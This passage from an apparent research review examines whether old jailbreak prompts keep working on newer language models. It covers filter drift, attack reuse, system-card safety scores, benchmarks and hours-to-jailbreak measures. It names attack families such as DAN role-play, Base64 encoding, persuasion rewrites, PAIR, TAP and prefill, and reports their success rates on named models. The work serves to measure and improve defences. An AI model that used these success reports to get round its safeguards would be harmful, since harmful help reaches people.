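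The same jailbreak prompt can also score differently from run to run. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 prompts, made from 33 jailbreak methods and StrongREJECT's 313 questions, on 20 open models. They sampled ten replies per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and scored each with StrongREJECT. The ten scores were identical for most prompts, but they differed by at least 0.75 for about a quarter of prompts and ranged from 0, the lowest possible score, to 1, the highest, for nearly one in five.

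Angell and colleagues report a prompt's average score over ten replies separately from its best score. The best score is closer to what an attacker could get by trying repeatedly.

### Five DAN prompts

Small samples are another problem. In a pilot, Failure First, a research programme on adversarial AI safety, ran old jailbreaks from several periods on two small open models, with five prompts per period. None of the five DAN-era prompts from 2022–23 succeeded on Llama 3.2 (3.2 billion parameters), and three succeeded on DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 billion).

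Ten attempts are too few to show that Llama is patched and DeepSeek isn't. The 95% confidence intervals, by the exact binomial method, run from 0% to 52% for Llama and from 15% to 95% for DeepSeek. If the two models were equally vulnerable and three of the ten attempts succeeded, all three would fall on the same model about one time in six. Llama and DeepSeek are also different models rather than two versions of one, so even a larger sample couldn't show the effect of an update.

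Failure First suggests that older attacks have lost more of their effectiveness than newer ones, but calls its findings preliminary. On Llama, the success rate was 0 out of 5 with DAN and 2 out of 5 with attacks from 2025 that exploit step-by-step reasoning, but on DeepSeek it was 3 out of 5 for both.

In the pilot, word matching gave DeepSeek an ASR of 80% over all 25 prompts, but a closer review by other language models reduced it to 36%. For Llama, the figure fell from 32% to 16%. Many of the errors came from encoded requests. The small models often failed to decode them and invented an innocent message instead, which word matching counted as a helpful answer.

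The gap was wider for the coding model GPT-5.2 Codex, which was tested on the full collection of 64 prompts. Word matching gave a success rate of 75%, while the review found no successes. Zero successes in 64 prompts puts the upper limit on the true success rate at about 6%, which is far more useful than a limit of 52%.

Word matching can also miss successful attacks. In one reply, Llama 3.3 70B described how to make a drug, then said at the end that it refused to give instructions. Word matching counted the reply as safe because it contained a refusal phrase.

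One of DeepSeek's three DAN successes was a vague and largely inaccurate answer about explosives. Failure First counted it because the model had tried to comply. Under Huang and colleagues' criterion it would probably have failed, leaving 2 successes out of 5.

A re-test can reasonably measure either the model's willingness to answer or the usefulness of its answer. Willingness is the more direct test of a patch, because developers patch a jailbreak by making the model less willing to answer. It also gives earlier warning, since a more capable model with the same willingness could have given a working answer. Usefulness better measures what an attacker gained. A re-test can record both by scoring refusal and answer quality separately, and StrongREJECT's three ratings already allow this if researchers publish them alongside the combined score.

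## How far later jailbreaks reuse earlier ones

By the time an archived jailbreak prompt fails on a new model, many users have moved on to other prompts. How much a tester can learn from the failure depends on how different the newer prompts are from the archived one. If they reword old techniques, training the model to resist those techniques also blocks many of the newer prompts, but blocking only the old wording does very little. If they use new techniques, neither fix helps much, and re-testing the archive reveals little about current attacks.

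One way to measure how closely later jailbreaks resemble early ones is to train a filter on the early ones and check whether it detects the later ones. This reverses the usual re-test, because it tests new prompts against an old filter.

### A filter trained on one month of prompts

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* with prompts dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small version of Llama 3.2 on labelled examples from the first month only, to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary requests.

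Such a filter's false-negative rate is the share of jailbreaks it misses, and its false-positive rate is the share of ordinary prompts it wrongly flags. A stricter setting misses fewer jailbreaks but flags more ordinary prompts, so comparisons between filters only make sense at the same false-positive rate. That rate has to be very low in practice, because a service with a million ordinary prompts a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%.

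| Share of jailbreaks missed | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| **Last month of data only** | | |
| Trained on the first month only | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks that the fixed filter missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, so it still caught 94.5% of them in the last month. The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The team ran the last-month comparison only once, and when they repeated the main experiment with ten random seeds, the fixed filter's overall miss rate was 4.2%, plus or minus 2 percentage points.

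Retraining recovered nearly all of the loss, even without new human labels. Each week the current filter labelled the new prompts, and the team trained the next filter on those labels. This can only work if most new jailbreaks look enough like old ones for the filter to label them correctly, so its success is also evidence of reuse.

Self-training worked less well when the team supplied human labels for one week instead of one month. At a 1% false positive rate, the self-trained filter then missed 2.5% of jailbreaks, slightly more than the 2.0% missed by a filter that was never retrained. A filter given human labels every week missed 0.2%. When a filter starts with too few examples, its mistakes apparently carry over into later versions.

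### Seventy-four templates, three thousand prompts

Most of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the paper are simulated, although it describes its data as real user interactions. The 19,650 ordinary prompts do come from logged chatbot conversations.

About 900 of the prompts come from the collection of Shen and colleagues. Piet's team relabelled 2,674 entries from it by hand and with keyword searches, and kept about a third. Many of the rest were long role-play stories written for one forbidden question that wouldn't work with any other.

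The other 3,000 come from Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors voted on jailbreak prompts. The team recovered 188 archived copies of the site and estimated each template's votes (upvotes minus downvotes) for every day. They drew ten templates for each day. On average, half the draws selected templates with probability proportional to their total votes, to imitate beginners who pick something well known. The rest used probability proportional to how fast templates were gaining votes, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest trend. The team paired each draw with a different harmful question.

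Only 74 templates came up in these draws, each about 40 times on average. Popular templates return month after month, so the filter may already have trained on the same template with a different question attached. Real users also copy popular templates, so some repetition is realistic. But the low miss rates therefore partly measure how well a filter recognises repeated text, not whether it can recognise an old technique in new words.

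The dates cause a similar problem. A template enters the data only on the day its vote total peaked, which may be long after someone wrote it. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks reached websites an average of 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord, and that variants of one early prompt turned up on other forums about a month after the original. Some "later" prompts in the test are therefore probably related to prompts already circulating in the first month.

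A stricter test would put every copy and close variant of a template in either the training data or the test data, never both. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) partly did this by holding out one whole type of jailbreak at a time. Its filter recognised some held-out types almost perfectly, but only because similar types remained in the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) held out whole datasets instead and found large gaps between filters' performance on familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

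### New to the filter, old to everyone else

Piet and colleagues also tried their retrained filter on two automated attacks that were not in its training data, GCG and AutoDAN. It caught only 14% of the GCG prompts that drew harmful answers, and 10% of the AutoDAN ones. A filter trained on the hand-written jailbreaks of 2023 would have given a developer very little protection against either attack.

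To catch unfamiliar attacks, the team built a second detector based on what a prompt does. When a reply seems harmful, a language model separates the template from the question. The detector then re-tests the template by putting ten other harmful questions into it and sending them to the open model Mistral 7B. It flags the template if the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm. This detector caught 79% of the harmful GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. On ordinary jailbreaks it did worse than the retrained filter, missing 4.1% of the effective ones at a false-positive rate of 1%.

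An attack that is missing from a filter's training data can still be an old one. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, a ready-made filter, on 100 plainly worded unsafe requests and 300 jailbreak prompts. The filter caught 72% of the plain requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% under three attacks that weren't in its training data. The lowest figure was for Base64, a standard text encoding that researchers had used in jailbreaks since at least early 2024.

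*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) gives a more recent example from live traffic. The Chinese company Sangfor put a filter into service on 30 March 2026, after training versions of it on about 200,000 records. Over the next three months, monitoring found three jailbreak techniques that got past it, one of them a form of role-play. DAN was based on role-play in 2022, so either the filter's training data covered it poorly or this version differed a lot from familiar ones. The team selected these cases because filters struggle with them, so the cases don't show how common such misses are.

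These results suggest that a filter generalises well to close variants of the jailbreaks it has seen but badly to ones that look different, even if they use an old technique. A model with extra safety training may generalise better than a small filter, but the failure of an old prompt isn't enough to show that it does.

### Describing new attacks in old terms

Researchers have also compared the techniques directly. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, treat jailbreaks as combinations of reusable "adversarial skills". They split published attacks by date, build a dictionary of techniques from the earlier ones, and measure how much of the later ones the dictionary can describe. In general, dictionary learning approximates each item as a weighted sum of a few entries:

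later attack ≈ a₁ × technique 1 + a₂ × technique 2 + …

Most of the weights are zero. If a few old entries closely match the later attack, little of that attack is missing from the dictionary. A large remaining error means the attack has some feature that the earlier ones lack.

A close match doesn't by itself show reuse. A larger dictionary fits almost anything better, so the fit would improve as more attacks were added even if later attackers had borrowed nothing. One useful control is to describe ordinary prompts with the same dictionary, since a good fit there would mean that the entries are too general. Another is to build a dictionary from the later attacks and use it to describe the earlier ones. If that works equally well, the two periods share techniques, but that result wouldn't show that new techniques are becoming rare.

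A new prompt might succeed by combining two techniques that a model resists separately. The dictionary would correctly classify the prompt as old material, but both original jailbreaks would fail when replayed, even though the model is vulnerable to the combination.

Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, that categories written by people need not match how a model represents the prompts. They collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers published over two years and fed them to Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with weak safety training. For each prompt, they recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) at one middle layer. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, prompts from different attack families often lay close together despite their different wording.

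This supports the idea that many published attacks are variations on a few themes, but a two-dimensional plot exaggerates overlap because points that are far apart in the full data can land close together. Even 25 dimensions kept only 73% of the variation in the data, so two must have kept less. Mistral also rarely refuses, so it may represent many jailbreaks alike because it's about to answer all of them. A model with stronger safety training might separate them more.

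The same team then fine-tuned Mistral on small sets of these jailbreaks and tested it on 2,000 prompts from another collection, WildJailbreak. After training on 50 jailbreaks chosen to cover as much of the activation space as possible, the model refused 141 of the prompts. With 100 chosen the same way, it refused 498. Training on old attacks therefore carried over to prompts from elsewhere, though about three-quarters of them still didn't get an outright refusal. Choosing the 100 jailbreaks at random led to 461 refusals, so avoiding near-duplicates helped only a little.

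### Published jailbreaks that still worked

Sometimes an old jailbreak still works unchanged. In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) report that many leading models, including commercial ones, were still vulnerable to a jailbreak method posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier. They then developed it into a broader attack, which worked on nearly all the models they tried.

The attack had changed by the second result, so that result is not a re-test. The first is close to one, but the paper doesn't name the vulnerable models or give success rates. It's also unclear whether the team used the exact text from Reddit or only the method, and there is no earlier measurement to compare with. The first result does show that not every developer had blocked the method after seven months of publicity. When Fire and colleagues reported their own attack, several companies didn't reply,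 and others said jailbreaks fell outside their reward programmes for security flaws.

A clearer case comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) took a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 and ran it unchanged on the successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. V4-Pro had refused every harmful request when asked plainly, but with the old jailbreak the attack success rate was 100% in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

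Since the baseline rate was zero, the jailbreak accounts for the whole result. Struppek and colleagues give no baseline for V3.2, but a 100% success rate rules out even a partial patch. They also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the jailbreak did not make its answers useless.

V4-Pro was a new release, so DeepSeek could have trained it against a jailbreak already public for its predecessor. The team also used DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have added a filter. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and nobody can patch copies that people have already downloaded, but that doesn't explain this failure.

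Developers differ greatly in how well they block known jailbreaks. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025), from the testing company Giskard, used only well-documented jailbreak techniques. Every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of the attacks. Every Google model except the then-new Gemini 3.0 Pro resisted less than half.

### One prompt on 23 models

In 2026 an independent researcher published a test of one jailbreak prompt on 23 models from seven companies. The researcher had written the prompt in September 2025 and later found that others had already documented every technique in it. The test used 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. A reply counted as a success only if an automatic judge gave it the highest StrongREJECT score.

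Newer models generally did much better than older ones from the same company:

- **Anthropic:** The prompt worked every time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5.
- **Moonshot:** The success rate fell from 99.4% on Kimi K2.5 to about 20% on Kimi K3. When the models reasoned before answering, it fell from 23.5% to zero.
- **Meta:** Llama 4 Maverick answered nearly everything. The newer Muse Spark 1.1 gave no successful answers, and filters blocked most or all of the requests.
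- **Google:** Gemini 3.5 Flash resisted better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the prompt still sometimes worked. Without reasoning, 3.1 Pro answered 26 of the 29 requests about cyberattacks.

Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 requests when asked plainly and none when they were placed inside the jailbreak. As with GPT-3.5 in November 2023, something about the template probably triggered the refusals.

The improvement across generations is large, but it's hard to tell what the developers fixed. The researcher had begun reporting the prompt to them in September 2025, so some may have trained their models or filters against this particular text. The researcher also ran the test only once per setting. To find out whether the newer models resist the underlying techniques, someone would have to test prompts that combine those techniques in other ways.

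### Known techniques in new combinations

In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) tested combinations of 67 jailbreak techniques. Most of the techniques came from papers, code repositories and online forums, and a few were the team's own. Out of more than 100 million possible combinations, the team tested 1,000 chosen at random and 500 put together by an experienced red teamer. All were static attacks.

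They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks:

| Universal jailbreaks found | Of 1,000 random combinations | Of 500 expert combinations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |

No combination reached this level on the newest Claude and GPT models. The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, because the automatic judge missed 23.6% of the successes in a human-labelled sample and counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those error rates applied evenly, a jailbreak would have to work about 98% of the time to score above 75%.

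Grok 4.5 shows how misleading a single failed prompt can be. It gave only one partly harmful answer in the 23-model test, although in late 2025 the researcher had found its predecessor, Grok 4, among the easiest models to jailbreak. Yet more than three-quarters of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), some of the working jailbreaks used components that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes.

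The comparison with Grok 4.3 also suggests that the fix was limited to biology. Ten of the expert combinations had been universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The researcher who ran the 23-model test had noticed a biology warning in Grok's visible reasoning just before it refused biology requests. SpaceXAI, the developer, may therefore have added a safeguard that reacts to the topic of a request, which would leave the same techniques working on other topics.

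Timm and colleagues adapted most of the public techniques because they expected developers to have patched the exact texts that were widely shared. That expectation fits the ChatGPT prompts that worked again after rewording in 2023. The team didn't test the original texts alongside their own versions, so the results can't show how much the adaptation helped, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro required none.

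## The same test sets run release after release

Outside researchers usually compare a few versions of a model in a single paper. Developers test every major release and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. A card often gives scores for the new model and its predecessors on the same prompts, so developers have the longest series of re-tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, however, that readers generally shouldn't compare its scores with those in older cards, because OpenAI's policies, graders and datasets change over time. OpenAI instead re-runs the older models on the current test. It uses the latest version of each, so "GPT-5.5" in such a table may differ from the GPT-5.5 people used at launch.

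Two Anthropic system cards show the danger of comparing scores when the tests differ. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless replies to 98.76% of plainly worded harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports 94.67% without a system prompt. The 2025 test was only in English, while the 2026 test covered seven languages, and Anthropic routinely updates the prompts.

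The comparison within each card is sound. Opus 4.1 improved on Opus 4's score of 97.27%. Mythos 5.1 fell below Mythos 5's score of 97.09%, and the share of harmful replies nearly doubled, from 2.9% to 5.3%.

Anthropic attributes the gap between the new model and Opus 5 (96.34%) mainly to requests about illegal drugs. The new model tended to refuse the explicit request but then add practical details meant to reduce harm, which Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted as failures. On the Claude website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, Fable 5 scored 99.54% and Fable 5.1 scored 99.53%. All these scores are baselines, because none of the requests contained a jailbreak.

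### StrongREJECT on three Claude models

Anthropic's Claude 4 system card of May 2025 reports a jailbreak test based on StrongREJECT. A version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 without safety training applied known jailbreak techniques to each harmful request. The table gives jailbreak success rates, so lower is safer. "Thinking" means that the model reasoned at length before it answered.

| Model | At least one jailbreak worked | Same, with thinking | Average of three best techniques | Same, with thinking |
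|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.95% | 10.22% | 8.09% | 4.05% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.71% | 2.24% | 2.66% | 1.38% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 18.21% | 2.24% | 7.14% | 1.17% |

Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks far better than Sonnet 3.7 on every measure. With thinking off, the share of requests for which at least one jailbreak worked fell from 32% with Sonnet 3.7 to 18% with the larger Opus 4, but the average for the three best techniques barely changed.

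Anthropic also seems to count success differently in the two kinds of column. If each technique had one yes-or-no trial per request, the three-technique average would be at least a third of the "at least one" rate. For Sonnet 3.7 without thinking, a third of that rate is 10.65%, but Anthropic reports an average of 8.09%. Partial scores or repeated trials could explain the lower average.

The same attacker generated new attacks against each of the three models. This avoids the problem in Takemoto's study, where each GPT-3.5 snapshot wrote the attacks on itself. Anthropic ran the test without the extra protections it had placed around Opus 4, so the improvement came from the models.

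Three months later, Anthropic treated Opus 4.1 as a small update, ran a shortened set of safety tests and did not report a StrongREJECT score.

Later comparisons used other tests. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports better resistance to misuse than in Sonnet 4.6, but minor regressions under two known kinds of attack. In one, the attacker supplies a harmful system prompt, and in the other, called prefill, writes the start of the model's reply.

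### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares five generations on one set of difficult conversations, modelled on real use. These aren't jailbreaks either, but they show how the baseline moved. Each score is the share of replies that broke no OpenAI policy, and ▼ marks a fall from the column before:

| Category | GPT-5.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
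| Violent crime | 95.5% | 97.5% | 97.1% ▼ | 94.0% ▼ | 93.4% ▼ |
| Non-violent crime | 99.0% | 99.3% | 100% | 98.7% ▼ | 98.7% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% ▼ | 96.2% |
| Hate | 80.8% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 100% | 98.2% ▼ |
| Self-harm | 92.6% | 96.1% | 98.7% | 91.7% ▼ | 94.5% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 87.7% | 83.1% ▼ | 80.0% ▼ | 70.8% ▼ |
| Sexual content | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.3% ▼ | 94.4% | 94.8% |
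| Sexual content, minors | 91.6% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 93.8% ▼ | 97.3% |

GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 in six of the eight categories. OpenAI's comment in this card is about GPT-5.6, which it says performs similarly to earlier models except on gore. OpenAI doesn't explain the drop on gore, but notes that users it believes are under 18 get additional protections.

OpenAI doesn't state how many conversations each category contains, but the scores suggest 53 for extremism and 65 for gore, because every score, including those of two smaller GPT-5.6 models, matches a whole number out of those totals. If so, GPT-5.5 failed four extremism conversations and GPT-5.4 failed none, a difference that could be chance. The decline on gore is more convincing, because acceptable replies would have fallen from 57 out of 65 for GPT-5.2 to 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and to 39 and 38 for the smaller models.

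In another test in the same card, simulated users put pressure on the model over long conversations about mental health. The share of acceptable replies fell from 98.5% for GPT-5.4 to 82.0% for GPT-5.5, then rose to 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol only with GPT-5.5 would have shown a large improvement, but most of that gain only reversed the previous release's decline. The self-harm score did not recover, falling from 97.7% to 86.8% and then to 85.6%.

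### Tests built to break earlier models

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against jailbreaks using attackers that adapt during a conversation. If an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in all n. The grader must be very reliable, because the model fails if the grader wrongly flags even one of the n replies.

OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as robust as GPT-5.5. OpenAI was still changing the test and called the results, including regressions against earlier models, "directional rather than definitive". That caution is reasonable for small differences, but it also means the results don't yet establish whether any GPT-5 release was less robust to jailbreaks than an earlier model.

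Two months later, the Astra card included a static test much closer to a replay. OpenAI used automated attackers to write prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, then ran the fixed set on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Astra refused at high rates, and more often than the two older models. OpenAI credits its robustness training for the difference.

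The older models were at a disadvantage, however. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each independently fails on a random 10% of prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts that broke the old model, the old model will score 0% on that set and the new one about 90%. OpenAI doesn't state whether it kept only successful prompts, but it says lower scores for the older models are expected because the prompts were designed to break earlier models.

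To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise its training attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker not used in training. This is a good control for memorisation, but it doesn't remove the bias against older models, since both halves targeted past GPT models. The adaptive test in the same card is better evidence because its attackers adapt to the model they face. Astra improved on its predecessors in that test too, against attackers quite unlike those used in training.

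### Sets that models have outgrown

A fixed test set eventually becomes too easy. OpenAI's tests of prompt injection show how quickly this can happen. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page, rather than in the user's message. The GPT-5.6 card gives the share of known attacks that each version resisted:

| Test set | GPT-5.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.6 Sol |
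|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Connectors (links to other services) | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Search and function-calling | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | – | 91.0% |

The connectors test clearly separated GPT-5.1 from GPT-5.2, but it can't rank GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A perfect score could mean that a model resists prompt injection in general, or only that it resists these particular attacks. The second set suggests that GPT-5.4's resistance was specific to the attacks in the first. GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of the first set but only 69.7% of the second, which used stronger attacks in much the same format.

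OpenAI dropped both sets from the Astra card because recent models had saturated them, although GPT-5.6 Sol had still failed 9% of the second set. On a newer test, Astra raised the score from 96.23% to 99.79%. With scores this high, the change is clearer in the failure rate, which fell about eighteen-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

Developers respond to saturation by writing harder test sets. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI said it made its production-based test harder than the standard one so that the scores would still be informative. Each replacement makes the test useful again, but its scores can't be compared directly with scores on the old set.

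### Published prompts and unpublished results

A model's score can also rise because it was trained on the test. OpenAI lists StrongREJECT as one of its two jailbreak tests on its Safety Evaluations Hub. The benchmark has been public since 2024, so its questions, and discussions of the attacks on them, may be in any later model's training data, by accident or on purpose. Maple and colleagues add that developers can tune a model against a public judge as well as public prompts.

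Training a model on the test prompts is less clearly cheating for jailbreaks than it would be for an ordinary exam, because training on a known attack is a legitimate patch. But the resulting score isn't evidence about attacks that weren't in the training data.

Keeping the prompts secret solves this problem but makes the results harder to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest results, partly because those results depended on internal test software. Anthropic had also stopped disclosing some details about test material in its training data, though it still disclosed more about this than OpenAI or Google.

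Developers also decide which results to publish and how prominently. Simula found that Anthropic reported safety regressions in Mythos 5, including weaker resistance to prompt injection, but placed them under a reassuring headline. It found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The card for Fable 5.1 was more direct. Its opening summary states that the model handled plain harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models.

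A regression that a developer publishes is fairly strong evidence, because the company had an incentive to leave it out. Missing results are harder to interpret. Anthropic had an ordinary reason to run fewer tests on Opus 4.1, but without a StrongREJECT score, readers can't tell whether it would have done better or worse than Opus 4.

### The MLCommons benchmark

A benchmark run by an outside body avoids some of these problems. MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems, published version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then rewritten with published jailbreak techniques. They tested twelve attacks but excluded one because the automatic judge couldn't handle it. They keep the list of attacks and the finished prompts secret so developers can't train on them.

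Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% overall, but some kinds of attack worked much better than others. Role-play and templates, the approach DAN used, had the highest average rate at 35.7%. Attacks that wrap the request in a structured format came next at 32.8%. Encodings, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text were all between 12.0% and 14.9%. The general role-play technique still worked nearly four years after the original DAN, though the role-play prompts in this benchmark may look nothing like it.

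The attacks had the largest effect on requests that models normally refuse. For violent crime, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. The rate for sexual content, where models often complied with the plain request, fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

The three systems that gave fewer unsafe replies under attack were Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these models recognised the jailbreaks or just misunderstood them. They may later test separately for refusals triggered by a jailbreak's style, which would resemble the 1 + 1 test on GPT-3.5.

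Chance may also play a part. The published baseline rates are consistent with one reply per plain request, or 264 replies per model. At that sample size, a rate of 11% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a model could easily show a small drop under attack even if nothing had changed.

A drop of this kind doesn't make a model safe. The attacks in this benchmark lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average rate of unsafe replies, yet FAR.AI broke the model every time with one jailbreak copied from social media. The two tests used different requests and hosting services, but the results probably differ mainly because a benchmark averages over many attacks, most of which fail, while an attacker can choose the one that works.

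Version 0.5 of the benchmark found a rise of 19.8 percentage points under attack, compared with 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues decline to call this progress because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. In version 1.0, the three smaller models showed an average rise of about 21 points, close to the old result. If every model counts equally, the five larger ones averaged a rise of roughly zero. Much of the apparent improvement could therefore come from testing a different mix of models.

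Even the 11.08% baseline depends partly on how the team picked the requests, which may change in the next version. The team first ran about 12,000 candidate requests on twelve models. It kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two models, then preferred the ones that most models had handled safely.

The judge also makes mistakes. Compared with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If it flagged safe replies at that rate throughout the benchmark, a perfectly safe model would score 37.9%, higher than the average for any type of attack. The labelled replies must therefore have been much harder to judge than typical ones, perhaps because they included fewer plain refusals. So there's no simple way to correct the published rates, and if the judge's error rates differ between plain and altered requests, they could distort the gap between the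 two.

### Hours needed to find a new jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests safeguards with leading developers, also measures how long its experts need to break a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after GPT-5's release, Xander Davies describes his team's work at the institute. The team looks for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably produce accurate harmful help over the many exchanges that serious misuse would require.

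The team jailbroke one model in about 10 minutes, using a public attack it already knew. Jailbreaking another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours, over 40 times as long. If the public attack had failed on the second model, a replay would have ended with that failure. In the timed search, the team kept going until it found an attack that worked.

Once every archived prompt fails, the success rate on a fixed test set stays at zero however much safer later models become. The search for a new jailbreak can keep getting longer, so its length can still measure further improvement.

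Measuring how many hours testers need to find a jailbreak has its own drawbacks, and Davies calls it a rough metric. Outsiders can't repeat the test exactly, and a single search may end early through luck. Testers also improve with practice. If they find jailbreaks faster each year, a model that takes them as many hours to jailbreak as one tested a year earlier is probably better protected.

The time also varies with the type of harm. On one model, the team needed about 5 hours for requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. This model would therefore look far more secure in a re-test that used only biology questions than in one that used only insults or fraud. Davies reports a similar range across companies, from around 30 minutes to 5 hours for their latest models at the time.

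He attributes the gains mainly to developers' efforts, such as training against jailbreaks and adding separate classifiers that detect harmful conversations. In a competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, models with higher scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, resisted attacks a little better. Some people had expected more intelligent models to simply recognise manipulation and refuse, but the trend was far too weak to explain a 40-fold increase.

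The 5-hour and 10-minute figures are even better evidence for his view because both come from the same model, so the gap must be due to something specific to biology rather than a difference in ability. Accurate biological instructions could be harder to extract than other harmful text, but targeted safeguards are the more likely explanation for a gap this large. Davies has seen much less progress on models whose weights are public, since an attacker can remove the safeguards directly.

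At the time of the talk, his team had found a jailbreak for every model it had tested. More recent searches have sometimes found none. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the testing company Trajectory Labs had spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 on cybersecurity tasks, with more than 6,500 requests, and had found no universal jailbreak. This team would therefore have needed more time than that to find one. The testers, the tasks and probably the way of counting hours differed from the institute's, so the result doesn't show a tenfold improvement over the institute's seven hours.

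## Old and new attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

The 74-hour search on Fable 5.1 was for a universal jailbreak and covered only cybersecurity. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) instead counted individual harmful answers across a much wider range of requests. Nicola Franco heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) in Turin. The study's first version was subtitled *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, and a later revision added Fable 5.1.

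Fixed templates like those that worked in 2023 almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Persuasion, which takes a single prompt, almost never worked on Fable 5 either, but it worked on Fable 5.1 about once in 13 attempts.

### Four kinds of attack

The test set contains 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including cybersecurity, child safety, and medical and legal advice. Franco attacked the models with four families of jailbreak.

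The oldest family of attacks, static obfuscation, uses a toolkit called h4rm3l to disguise each request in six ways: Base64 encoding, a character cipher, a version split into pieces, a list of examples to imitate, a DAN-style role-play and a Wikipedia-style article. The disguises stay the same whatever the target replies.

In the persuasion attack, PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts), a second model rewrites the request once using techniques that work on people, such as appealing to authority or presenting the request as a hypothetical case. The second model doesn't receive the target's reply, so it can't improve a prompt that fails.

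The other two families are the adaptive methods PAIR and TAP. TAP, a branching tree search, could go up to three levels deep here. PAIR covered only some of the requests on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Franco dropped it for Fable 5.1 because of the cost, so its results can't be used to compare all three models.

During each attack, a scoring model flagged replies that looked harmful. A panel of five models from five companies then rated the flagged replies, and a reply counted as a successful jailbreak only if at least four rated it harmful. The panel received only flagged replies, so the study probably missed some jailbreaks.

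| Successful attempts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Static templates, out of 46,956 | 80 (0.17%) | 17 (0.04%) | not run |
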